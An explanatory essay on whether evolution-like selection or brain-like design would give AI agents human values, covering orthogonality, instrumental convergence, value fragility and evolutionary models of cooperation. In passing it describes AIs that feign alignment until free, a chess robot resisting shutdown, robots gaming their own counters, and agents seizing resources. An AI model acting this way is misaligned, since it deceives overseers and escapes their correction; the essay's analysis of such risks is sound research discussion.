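# Would evolution or shared architecture give artificial agents human-like values, and how close would be close enough?

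## What it would mean for an artificial agent to share human values

An artificial agent is a computer system that chooses actions in order to bring something about. AI safety researchers have long disagreed about whether such agents will have values that resemble human ones once they are much more capable than people. Optimists offer two main reasons to expect a resemblance. The first is that competition and cooperation shaped human values over evolutionary time, and similar pressures might shape artificial minds in the same way. The second is that a mind that learns as a brain does, with similar drives, might come to want similar things. Sceptics doubt that either process would make an agent's ultimate aims human-like, and many add that a very powerful agent could cause serious harm even if its values closely matched ours. These doubts need separate treatment because the second would remain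 even if the first were resolved.

### Values and what shapes them

Decision theorists describe what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent that maximises utility estimates how likely each action is to lead to each outcome, weights the outcomes' numbers by those probabilities, and takes the action with the highest total. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that the full calculation is intractable, so people and machines can only approximate it, some much more closely than others ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term prospects). Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, denies that a single function lies behind human choices. For example, a hungry person eats without restraint, but the same person remembers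 their diet when less hungry. The utility function is still a useful idealisation because it lets us state precisely where two agents disagree. But an argument that assumes an agent relentlessly maximises one function is weaker when applied to agents that don't.

A final value is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something it wants because it helps to obtain something else. Money is an instrumental value for most people. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, borrows the philosopher William Frankena's list of final values, which includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and good reputation. An agent can also pursue anything on that list instrumentally. A machine with no curiosity might still do excellent science if it understood that the results would be useful later, but it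 would stop once they were no longer useful.

Selection pressure is any feature of an environment that causes some variants of an agent to survive or multiply more than others. In Heylighen's example, poison killed animals that ate bitter berries, and the survivors' descendants have a sense of taste that makes them spit the berries out before the poison can act. Their dislike of bitterness takes the place of the selection that produced it. The animals only want to get rid of the taste and don't consider reproductive success. Developers also exert selection pressure when they keep the version of an AI system that scores best and discard the rest.

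A mind's cognitive architecture is how it is built, and it has three layers. The first is the learning method, the procedure by which experience changes the mind, such as trial and error or text prediction. The second is the built-in drives or rewards, which determine what counts as good or bad before any learning happens. People have pain, hunger and a liking for company, while a machine has whatever reward signal its designers wrote. The third is the body or hardware, which matters because software that can copy itself exactly may have little reason to care whether any one copy survives, as the philosopher Bostrom (2012) observed in *The Superintelligent Will*. Two minds can match in one layer and differ in the others. A brain-like learning method, for example, would not by itself give a machine good social motives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers a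 hypothetical AI modelled on the brain and treats it as an unsolved problem what code would give it those motives.

### Three kinds of resemblance

Suppose two sisters, Ann and Beth, look after their elderly father, and both want him to be happy. Neither has noticed that Ann uses "happy" to mean that he judges his life to be going well, while Beth uses it to mean that he feels cheerful from one hour to the next.

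The sisters behave alike in ordinary circumstances. Both visit on Sundays, cook the meals he likes, and call the doctor when he coughs. This is the weakest kind of resemblance, because agents can behave alike even when their final values have nothing in common. A third sister who cared only about the inheritance might do all the same things.

Ann and Beth also rank most outcomes alike. The third sister does not, since she would rank an early death with a generous will above a long and contented old age. Slate Star Codex's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), a blog essay, finds the same pattern in surveys of whole countries. Scandinavia scores highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, but Latin America scores highest when they ask about positive emotion. Someone with Ann's idea of happiness would call Finland happier than Costa Rica, and someone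 with Beth's would disagree, but both would put Costa Rica far above North Korea. They might agree on 99.9% of such questions and never discover that they had different concepts.

A much stricter test is whether agents would choose the same best outcome when almost anything is possible. If each sister had complete control over her father's surroundings and brain, and cared only about happiness as she understands it, Beth would keep him in permanent euphoria. Ann would make sure he rated his life ten out of ten every day, whether or not he felt much of anything. Each would be appalled at the other's choice. Slate Star Codex compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area, which share track through the city and then split off in opposite directions.

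These last two tests are only loosely connected. Two agents could rank a thousand outcomes identically, except that the first agent's last choice is the second's favourite. They would disagree about only 999 of the 499,500 pairs of outcomes, or 0.2%, yet the second agent would most want what the first least wants. The example is contrived, and realistic differences in values may look nothing like it, but it shows that two agents can agree about nearly everything without wanting to build the same world. Good conduct in familiar settings is an even weaker basis for inferring that they would, because it does not even establish that they rank outcomes alike.

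### The orthogonality thesis

The best-known reason to doubt that a very intelligent machine would share human values is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goals. Bostrom, who named the thesis, pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles (orthogonal), with a possible agent at nearly every point on the graph. One agent might be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

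He starts by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal, because the search works the same way whatever the plan is for. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* illustrates this with paperclips. If aliens offered people a million dollars for each paperclip, nobody would have special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would ask factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce and whether there is a better plan. An agent that wanted paperclips without being paid could ask the same questions and get the same answers. Arbital distinguishes a weak form of the thesis, that such an agent exists somewhere among the possible designs, from a strong form, that pursuing a goal requires no ingenuity or mental contortion beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

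A natural objection is that such an intelligent agent would see that making paperclips is pointless. Bostrom first replies by drawing on David Hume, who held that beliefs motivate action only when combined with a desire. On that view, an agent could learn every truth about what is worthwhile and still have no motivation to pursue it. Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom adds two replies that don't depend on it. An agent's existing desires might override any motivation its beliefs supplied, or a highly intelligent agent might not acquire the motivating beliefs.

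He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and planning ability is what makes an agent powerful. If true rationality requires sensible ends, as a philosopher might insist, then the paperclip maker is irrational, but it is no less capable.

The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Arbital acknowledges that the thesis also contradicts one philosophical position, which holds that any mind that understands what is right must be moved by it, however that mind is built. The argument is strong for readers who do not hold that view.

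### Possible minds and likely minds

The argument, though, only establishes which minds could exist. Bostrom says in a footnote that the combinations are logically possible, but that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent some particular goal. Arbital describes the thesis as a claim about all possible designs, with no bearing on which ones engineers will choose to build. It also mentions a theoretical design, AIXI-tl, whose goals can only concern its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. So defenders of orthogonality already accept that a given architecture may suit some goals and exclude others.

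It is easy to slip from "possible" to "likely" without noticing. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the modest claim that training a system to be very capable does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Such a goal could still be likely or unlikely, depending on how the system is produced. Similarly, most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but a page from a novel will consist of words because of how novels are written.

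*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people in the field often make this mistake. In an informal poll on what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 of 16 respondents answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. This evidence is thin, since 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility when the question was reworded. The complaint is sound even if the confusion is rarer than the first poll suggests. If nearly all developers want systems that get on with people, and such systems are not much harder to make than others, then most systems may turn out that way, however many hostile designs are possible.

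The selection and architecture arguments belong in this gap. Both concern the process that produces a mind, which Bostrom also considers when he turns from what is possible to what is likely. He would not be surprised if an intelligent alien had motives related to food, injury and offspring, since evolution produced it, and he adds that a member of a social species might resent free-riders and care about its reputation. A faithful digital copy of a human brain might inherit the motives of the original. He also remarks that Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains. He means this as a warning against assuming that other minds resemble ours, but it can also be used to support the architecture argument. If shared construction explains why human minds are so similar, a machine with enough of that construction might be similar too. The comparison does not show how much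 would be enough, or in which of the three layers. Bostrom expects that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like ones, but this is also a claim about likelihood, so orthogonality does not support it.

Several recent writers accept the possibility claim and argue only about what will happen. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* calls orthogonality almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligent descendants of today's language models (systems that learn by predicting human text). It argues that complex systems tend towards cooperation and that these descendants would carry human values with them. Heylighen agrees that language models absorb values along with knowledge from what people write, and concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. This does not refute Bostrom, because a fact about one family of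 machines cannot show that other kinds of mind are impossible, but it deserves consideration as a forecast about that family.

Arguments from selection need not favour human values, however. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also separates logical from empirical orthogonality and accepts the logical kind. It predicts that competition would favour agents that value intelligence itself, and that these agents would not be particularly kind to people. A related idea, instrumental convergence, is the claim that agents with very different final values will seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. Agents could seek all the same means as we do and still share none of our final values.

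### The optimistic argument and its critics

Stated in full, the case for expecting things to go well has two premises:

1. The process that produces advanced artificial agents will give them values similar to human values.
2. Agents with values similar to human values will bring about a future that people would find acceptable.

The argument works only if "similar" means the same thing in both premises. Evidence for the first premise usually comes from behavior in familiar situations. The second may require much more than similar behavior in those situations, because it concerns agents with the power to choose among outcomes nobody has yet had to compare. Evidence that machines behave like Ann and Beth on an ordinary Sunday does not establish what they would do with complete control.

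Orthogonality bears on the first premise. It removes any guarantee that an agent will share human values, but it doesn't settle how likely that is. Two other objections challenge the same premise. One is that selection determines only means, so an agent that cooperates because it benefits from cooperating may value cooperation only instrumentally. The other is that human kindness depends on particular features of our ancestry and brains. Grace describes two ways in which training on human examples could fail to produce human values. The learned values may be slightly wrong because the set of examples is finite. Or the system may have unrelated goals, understand its situation, and act as its trainers wish until it is free to do otherwise. The second failure is far worse, because the resulting values could be almost anything. Without it, Grace thinks the remaining gap between the system's values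 and ours might be very small.

The fragility of value is the claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would be worth little by the right ones. It challenges the second premise. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith explains its role in the pessimistic argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In his reconstruction, current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, the world such AIs most want would be nearly worthless to people, and superintelligent ones will be able to bring it about. He then gives a more general version, which requires only that the drives are not exactly right. Someone who makes this version of the argument can accept nearly all of the optimist's first premise and still predict disaster.

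Both sides of this exchange assume an agent that shapes the future according to its own values. Carlsmith thinks developers should avoid building one and aim instead for systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize control. Such a system could be safe even if its motives were quite alien, as long as it did refuse those opportunities. A person can therefore reject the optimistic argument without expecting catastrophe.

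The phrase "human values" is also problematic because people's values differ. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values*, Grace imagines a utilitarian and a Christian who work together against poverty today. Given vastly more power, the utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible, might replace humanity with efficient producers of pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to the glory of God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss. They might come to agree after learning more and resolving their inner conflicts, but Grace suspects that some differences would remain, and that the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected.

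Human values would then span a range. Grace finds this hopeful because a future controlled by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse in expectation, from any one person's point of view, than a future controlled by other people. But this is reassuring only to the extent that those other people could be trusted with that much power. If the utilitarian and the Christian are right to dread each other's futures, an AI's values could be as close to ours as other people's are and still not be close enough.

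## Goals that selection favours in almost any agent

Whether an AI's values would fall in the human range depends on the process that produced them. Selection is one of the two processes that optimists point to, and the main difficulty with it is that it works on behaviour. A lion catches the slowest gazelle whatever the gazelle wanted, and a developer keeps the highest-scoring model whatever the model was trying to do. Because an agent's wants affect how many copies it leaves only through its actions, selection can't favour one set of wants over another if both lead to the same actions.

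### One behavior, many possible aims

Suppose a company with a fleet of warehouse robots scraps the slowest every month and copies the software of the fastest. One robot wants parcels to reach their destinations. Another wants a high number on its delivery counter. A third wants to keep running, and has worked out that slow robots get scrapped. All three deliver parcels as fast as they can, so the company keeps them all. It then moves the fleet to a site where robots can edit their own counters and none are scrapped. The first robot keeps delivering, the second sets its counter to the largest number it will hold, and the third no longer has a reason to deliver anything. The company could not have predicted this from the robots' identical delivery records.

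A simple case shows how much selection can leave open. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, only five of which ever occur in the environment where agents compete. Ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. Even if selection is so severe that only agents with one particular order for the five familiar outcomes survive, 30,240 rankings remain. In exactly half of these, the agent's favourite outcome is one that its ancestors never had the chance to choose. Some of the remaining rankings may be much more likely than others, but selection in that environment cannot narrow them any further.

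Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, model how the same behaviour can be ideal in one environment and fatal in another. Each copy of an AI agent must either finish its task or obey a rule that conflicts with it. Copies that take the rewarded action multiply, and the rest leave no copies. In a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, agents that always finish the task outgrow all others, whatever objectives their designers gave them. In a second environment, people reward finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying the rule in the other 20%, and within a generation they reward the same action for every copy. Agents that always finish the task die out the first time people reward obeying the rule, which takes five generations on average.

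In the second environment, the population grows fastest when 80% of copies finish the task and 20% obey the rule. Each copy then has only a 68% chance of reward (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% for a copy that always finishes the task. The mixed population still grows faster because all copies face the same verdict, and some survive whichever way it goes. If each copy were judged independently, always finishing the task would be best again. So selection does not reliably produce agents that maximise their own chance of reward.

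### Means that suit almost any end

Selection constrains an agent's means much more than its final goals. An agent that is destroyed early leaves no copies, whatever it wants. Even without any history of selection, a planning agent can reason that it should preserve itself, because it can do little for its goal once it no longer exists. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* using the example of a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. Being switched off would prevent it from winning more games, so it has a reason to resist. His later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) points out that a simple chess-playing utility function contains no penalty for murder. The robot could therefore be dangerous without any malice or fear of death.

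In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro predicts that such systems will try to improve themselves, make their goals explicit, act consistently, guard their goals against change, protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom's similar list of five goals adds the pursuit of better technology, and he is more careful about exceptions.

| Means | Why it serves many goals | When the reason weakens |
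|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists later can act for its goal later. | Copies or successors with the same goal can do the work. |
| Keeping the same final goals | A future self with new goals would work for those instead. A book-lover whom an arsonist had reprogrammed would burn books. | Other agents can see its goals, and a visible commitment to keep promises or take revenge would win better treatment. |
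| Better thinking | An improved algorithm helps with every later decision. | The knowledge costs more than it is worth, or a reliable adviser already has it. |
| Better technology | The same materials yield more of whatever the agent wants. | The research costs more than the tools would save. |
| More resources | Matter, energy and time can go into almost any project. | Rivals already hold them, or they cost too much to acquire. |

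Intelligence is useful for many goals, but not for every goal in every situation. Bostrom's example of the third exception is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and digests part of its own brain.

Selection less clearly favours consistency. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. They could drive in circles forever, wasting fuel and ending up nowhere better by their own standards. An opponent could also exploit such preferences for money. But Bostrom replies that agents who meet no clever opponents lose little by being somewhat incoherent, and save the effort of fixing it. Omohundro himself says that evolution and markets remove only the irrationalities that competitors are currently exploiting. He expects more consistency from an AI that can rewrite itself, because it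 could look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the early arguments for these goals intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to formalize them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro, objects to his use of people as evidence. He cites the human desire for self-improvement, but the paper points out that many people lack it and many reject high-powered careers. This shows that an intelligent agent can have a reason to gain power and not act on it. The reason still exists, though, and may matter more to an agent with one overriding goal than to people with many competing ones.

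Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for these instrumental goals because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns, for example, without feeling an urge to. A superintelligent agent that wanted only to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as that helped it calculate more digits. If it later found that it could calculate more by destroying humanity, he expects it would do so immediately. Sharing instrumental goals can even cause conflict, since two agents that need the same matter and energy have a reason to fight over them.

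### Why animals want more than offspring

Selection can nevertheless turn a means into an end, as it did when it made animals dislike bitter berries and hungry people want food for its own sake. This looks like bad design, because an animal that wanted only descendants, and treated food, sex and safety as means, would never eat a meal that did its lineage no good. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that such an animal would indeed do best, provided it fully understood how its actions affected its reproductive success.

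No animal understands that much. One obstacle, as *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) explains, is that parents have too few children to learn from. Suppose that 60% of children survive on one diet and 50% on another, and that a parent raises four children on each. More children will survive on the worse diet 26% of the time, and the two diets will tie another 26% of the time. So even after raising eight children, the parent has less than an even chance of having seen the better diet do better.

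Hunger and taste, by contrast, provide feedback at every meal. Robson compares them to the scores that a chess program such as Deep Blue assigns to pieces and positions. The program cannot search to the end of the game, so it relies on scores that summarize what tended to win in many complete games. Similarly, an appetite lets one animal benefit from the experience of many ancestors. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), Robson proves that an animal with suitable appetites can learn optimally using a simple rule of thumb, without beliefs about probabilities.

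Samuelson and Swinkels analyse a different obstacle, which is that an animal can misjudge its situation. In their model, someone must decide whether to eat. Their probability of surviving to reproduce is *p* if they eat and *q* if they don't. They should eat whenever *p* − *q* is above zero, but they have only an estimate, *d*, of that difference. If they value survival at 1 and the act of eating at *y*, they will eat whenever *y* + *d* is above zero. With flawless estimates, the best value of *y* is zero, so they would get no pleasure from eating itself. With flawed estimates, some other value almost always does better. For example, a person who has never seen a famine might estimate that a risky meal lowers their chances by 3 percentage points when it raises them by 5. If they value eating at 0.1, they will still eat, which is the right choice.

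This theory helps to predict which means will become ends. An action needs to be pleasurable in itself only to the extent that the agent doesn't understand its consequences. People who like sex, and know that courtship leads to it, don't need a separate liking for courtship. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion by separating what the species has learned through selection from what the individual can observe. A long history of selection has established that food is good, but only the individual can see where the food is today. In their model, the best utility function values certain actions directly, as well as offspring, and the direct liking is stronger where the inherited information is more precise than the individual's own.

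The same kind of reasoning explains some oddities of human motivation. People find it harder to refuse a steak on the table than to stay home from a hunt. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that our ancestors could judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but were bad at judging when they could safely skip a meal, so a strong pull towards food within reach served them well. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a tool for ranking actions. In their model, the best tool compares success with a moving benchmark, so happiness drifts back to its long-term average, and people judge themselves against their own habits and their peers. These models explain facts that were already known, which is weaker support than a successful prediction. Still, they explain several puzzling facts with one assumption, that selection has to compensate for an animal's limited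 knowledge.

A want produced by selection can outlast its usefulness. Animals execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness. They act on wants and habits that worked for their ancestors, even when other behaviour would leave them more descendants in their present surroundings. A moth flies towards a lamp because flying towards light once brought moths together. People use contraception, and Rayo and Robson point out that fertility fell as incomes rose, even though richer parents could have afforded more children.

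So selection can fix an agent's final values as well as its means, but which values it fixes depends on what the agent cannot work out for itself. People like the taste of food partly because no brain is born knowing about nutrition. A machine that had learned about vitamin A from the scientific literature would not need to like carrots. If an AI were ignorant of different things than early humans were, the same selection pressure would give it different wants.

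### Would every successful mind get bored?

Selection might favour exploration in almost any agent without producing human boredom. In *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that most agents would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He is responding to the argument that competition would eliminate minds that didn't dislike repetition, because an animal that never tired of its usual food would never discover a better one. He also imagines a mind with every human value except boredom replaying a single experience until the end of time.

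A standard problem in statistics, the two-armed bandit, shows how little exploration that can be. A player faces two slot machines (the "arms"). One pays out 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the player doesn't know which is which. Sticking with the first machine that pays could mean playing the worse one forever, so it is worth trying both. In 1985 the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on how often a good player must try the worse machine. The limit applies to any strategy that does well in the long run whatever the two rates happen to be. Over a large number of rounds *T*, the average number of tries must be at least about ln *T* divided by a number that measures how easily the player can tell the machines apart. For these machines that number is

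0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

Since 1/0.0204 is about 49, a player who does as well as the limit allows tries the worse machine about 49 ln *T* times. That is roughly 680 tries (0.07%) in a million rounds, and only about 1,015 in a billion. By the millionth round, the player tries the worse machine about once every 20,000 rounds and pulls the same lever the rest of the time. The strategy doesn't require the player to find that tedious. Exploration is an instrumental value here, and the player needs less of it as the rounds go on.

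The calculation assumes that the machines never change, which favours Yudkowsky's side. If the payout rates were redrawn every 10,000 rounds, the player would have to relearn them each time and would play the worse machine in around 4.5% of rounds for as long as the game lasted. Animals' environments are more like that. Robson describes an experiment in which great tits, a garden bird, chose between two feeding options with unknown success rates. The birds gave up some immediate food to gain information, and came within 5% of the best possible payoff.

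An animal that can't calculate the value of information might explore better if it enjoyed new things, just as it eats better if it enjoys food. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, describes the play and curiosity found in many mammals as simple exploration drives of this kind, and thinks that competing AIs might develop similar values. This is plausible for agents that learn by trial and error in a changing world and can't plan their exploration in detail. But an agent that could plan it wouldn't need the drive, and an agent that controlled its surroundings would have less to discover.

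Even a lasting drive to explore might not resemble human boredom. In a bandit problem, a player returns to the worse slot machine because it might have improved. People tire of a favourite song even though they know it hasn't changed, and would often rather hear a slightly worse one. The usefulness of exploration doesn't show that every successful mind would share this preference for variety.

### Long competition and the goals that survive it

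The argument that selection leaves ends open has so far relied on outcomes that never occurred while the agents were competing. Over a long enough history, many more of these outcomes would occur. If all ten outcomes in the earlier example occurred, and each affected survival differently, severe selection would leave only one of the 3,628,800 possible rankings, and ends would be under as much pressure as means.

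The economist Robin Hanson (2014) applies this reasoning to aliens in *Cato Unbound*. He was replying to Jerome Barkow's suggestion that an alien species' character would reflect its early biology. For example, a species that became intelligent through competition for mates might try to impress us with art. Hanson thinks this might hold for aliens a thousand years ahead of us, but any we met would more likely be millions or billions of years ahead. By then their latest environment would have shaped them far more than their first one. Since physics and basic resources are the same everywhere, they might have grown alike, however different they were at first.

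He expects both their goals and their methods to be well adapted. They would be very patient, very cautious about any threat that could destroy all of them at once, and selfish about whatever they reproduce. They would work out in detail what humans could eventually do to help or hurt them and treat us accordingly, rather than being friendly or hostile in general.

Hanson allows one exception, which is that a species might take complete control of its own evolution early on and keep its original character forever. He thinks this would require so much coordination that the species would change a great deal before managing it. Partial control would only create a new environment to adapt to. If a majority of voters controlled a world government, for instance, selection would favour whoever was best at winning majorities.

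Two forum posts apply similar reasoning to AI. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* argues that an AI that makes paperclips would eventually be displaced by one that puts the same effort into surviving. One reply is that the paperclip maker could compete exactly as its rivals do and put off making paperclips until it had beaten them. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that it could pursue science and computing power in this way, but argues that just keeping the goal would put it at a disadvantage. It would have to keep working out what counted as a paperclip as its picture of the world changed, and reject changes to itself that would make it more competitive but weaken its attachment to paperclips.

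Even a small disadvantage would matter if it compounded. If an agent grew 1% more slowly than its rivals in every generation, they would be about 23,000 times its size after a thousand generations. But nobody knows whether the disadvantage would be anything like 1%. Software might need very few resources to store a goal and copy it exactly, and the disadvantage might shrink as the agent got better at designing its successors. According to the post, it would count against its view if increasingly capable systems kept their literal training targets while their concepts changed.

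The argument also holds only if the competition lasts. One agent might defeat all its rivals while it still had a narrow goal, and then prevent new rivals from arising. According to the post, keeping that much power would remain very hard. That is probably true, so the winner would need intelligence, but it might not come to value intelligence for its own sake.

Fierce competition doesn't always produce one kind of winner. Millidge points to plankton, which compete intensely in a nearly uniform ocean yet are enormously diverse. An organism has limited energy, so it can't be best at everything, and each successful species creates opportunities for others that exploit or counter it. The more common a strategy becomes, the greater the advantage of specialising in beating it. Competition among AIs might likewise favour several sets of values, and chance or history could determine which agents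 ended up with which.

Even if Hanson is right about convergence, it would mainly make agents that have adapted for a long time resemble one another. They would resemble people in some ways, since we also plan ahead, protect ourselves and look after our descendants. But his argument is no particular reason to expect them to care about music, or about the welfare of anyone who could neither help nor hurt them. Our descendants might lose those values too if they competed under the same conditions for long enough.

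Agents with the same adapted values could still want very different futures. Suppose two lineages of AIs each rank outcomes by how many of their own copies exist. Their utility functions fit the same description, and they would agree on almost every question about how to acquire resources. But they would disagree about who should have those resources, because each lineage's best outcome is one in which it has all of them and the other has none.

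## Whether selection among social agents produces kindness and fairness

Two lineages that each want every resource for their own copies have no reason to care about each other. People also descend from the winners of a long competition to leave offspring, yet most love their friends, and some give money to strangers they will never meet. Biologists and economists have found several ways selection can make agents help one another, but all of them depend on conditions that our ancestors faced and that artificial agents might not face.

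### When it pays to help

The donation game, a standard puzzle about cooperation, makes these conditions easy to compare. Two players meet, and each can give up 1 point to give the other 3. If both help, each gains 2 points, and if neither helps, each gets nothing. But a player does better by not helping, whatever the other does. When players meet at random and only once, those who never help leave more offspring and eventually replace the helpers, even though a population of helpers would be better off.

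Family ties can change this, as the biologist William Hamilton showed in 1964. A gene that makes its carrier help a sister can spread because the sister has a one-in-two chance of having inherited the same gene. Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping a relative when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that they share a gene by descent. In the donation game *r* must be more than 1/3, so selection favours helping a full sibling (1/2) but not a half-sibling (1/4) or a cousin (1/8). Selection for helping relatives requires inheritance that makes them alike and some cue, such as growing up together, that directs help towards them.

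Unrelated players can do well by helping if they are likely to meet again. Suppose that after each round, the same two players play another with probability *w*. A player using the strategy "tit for tat" helps in the first round and then does whatever the partner did last. Two such players earn 2 each per round for an average of 1/(1 − *w*) rounds. Someone who never helps gets 3 from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Helping therefore does better when 2/(1 − *w*) is more than 3, that is, when *w* is more than 1/3. If *w* is 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 20 each, compared with 3 for a player who never helps.

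Reputation can also sustain cooperation when partners rarely meet twice. If players know a stranger's record with probability *q*, selection can favour helping people with good records when *q* is more than 1/3. Selection can also favour forgiveness. When players sometimes make mistakes, a single mistake between two tit-for-tat players starts a long run of retaliation, and a more generous strategy that overlooks two betrayals in three (1 − *c*/*b*) does better. These results all require players who can recognise one another, remember what happened, and offer something the other wants.

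None of this requires kindness, however. Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* calls baboons that repay favours prudent rather than kind, and says a vampire bat feeds its neighbours for ultimately selfish reasons. A machine that could estimate *w* and *q* would help when it expected to gain overall and stop when it didn't.

### Feelings that others can read

Some valuable dealings are never repeated and have no witnesses. Suppose a shop owner needs someone to handle cash unsupervised. A purely calculating employee would steal, so the owner wouldn't hire someone they recognised as one. Someone who would feel terrible about stealing would leave the money alone, and would get the job if the owner could see what they were like. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Frank (1987) points out that although a blush may give away a lie, people known to blush have a great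 advantage where others need to trust them. His book *Passions Within Reason* (1988) extends the idea to love, sympathy, jealousy and rage, which commit people to promises and threats they would otherwise abandon.

Unlike reciprocity, this mechanism rewards sincerity. The owner is looking for an employee who will be honest even when it isn't in their interest, so someone who was honest only out of self-interest would fail the test. If Frank is right, then, selection can favour agents that value honesty for its own sake.

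The feeling must come with a visible sign that is hard to fake, and partners must be able to read it and choose whom to deal with. The sign is the weak point, because mutants who blushed but had no conscience would win people's trust, steal from them, and spread. Frank's 1987 model excludes these mutants by assuming that honesty is tied to its outward signs. That assumption might hold if a single emotion causes both the honest act and the blush, since a mutation that removed the guilt would then remove the blush too. Frank suggests that such emotions first evolved to help people resist temptation for the sake of later rewards, and that others learned to read them only afterwards. But if the feeling and its expression depend on partly separate mechanisms, a mutation could still change one without the other.

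*Emotions as strategic signals* argues that the game theory behind Frank's account has to rely on David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", the idea that rational people will keep agreements with others who are disposed to keep them. In the paper's view, critics have devastated this idea. Frank's theory still plausibly explains why human feelings go further than calculation would, but it works only if fakers are rare or easy to spot.

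### Acting as one would want everyone to act

The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, consider the opposite case, in which nobody can see anyone else's motives. In their model, pairs of agents meet and act on their preferences, and selection favours the preferences that earn the highest payoffs. An agent might start out selfish, altruistic, averse to inequality, or committed to a single action. They find that selection favours agents who maximise

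(1 − *κ*) × π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* × π(*x*, *x*).

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the agent's payoff when it does *x* and its partner does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what its payoff would be if its partner also did *x*. The weight *κ* runs from 0, for a purely selfish agent, to 1, for an agent that always does what would be best if everyone did it. Alger and Weibull compare the second motive to Kant's principle of acting only on rules you could want everyone to follow.

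The weight that selection favours equals assortativity, which is how much more likely an agent is to meet others of its own type than it would be by chance. If newcomers with new preferences are very rare, chance would almost never pair two of them, so assortativity is the probability that a newcomer's partner is also a newcomer. For siblings it is 1/2, because if a child inherits a rare trait from one parent, each sibling has an even chance of inheriting it too.

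In the donation game, an agent that helps loses 1 and its partner gains 3. The agent gives its loss of 1 a weight of 1 − *κ*, and gives the net gain of 2 it would get if everyone helped a weight of *κ*. It therefore helps when 2*κ* is more than 1 − *κ*, which means that *κ* must be more than 1/3. The same threshold applies to selection. A rare helper among non-helpers loses 1 each time it helps and receives 3 only when its partner is also a helper. With assortativity of 1/2, it gains 0.5 on average, while the non-helpers around it get almost nothing, so helping spreads. With assortativity of 0.2, it loses 0.4 on average, and helping dies out.

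Assortativity doesn't require family ties. Alger and Weibull imagine business schools with classes of 100. In one class, a teacher's new ideas about ethics influence 40 students. Half of all graduates go into business with a classmate, so an influenced graduate has about a 20% chance of having an influenced partner (0.5 × 39/99), which is too low for helping to survive in the donation game.

The result changes if graduates can tell who went to their school. Assortativity is then about 0.39 between classmates (39/99) and zero between graduates of different schools. Selection would favour people who help their classmates and nobody else. Alger and Weibull suggest that nationality, religion, language and profession could divide people in the same way, a suggestion they call arguably important but perhaps controversial.

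Agents with this kind of morality can be worse to deal with than selfish ones. In another of their examples, two people earn something only if they choose different actions. The one who chooses A gets 2, and the one who chooses B gets 1. A traveller visits a country where everyone always chooses A, so the locals earn nothing from each other. A selfish traveller would choose B, earning 1 and giving each local partner 2. But a traveller with *κ* = 1 would toss a coin, because that would be the best rule if everyone had to follow the same one, and local partners would average only 1.

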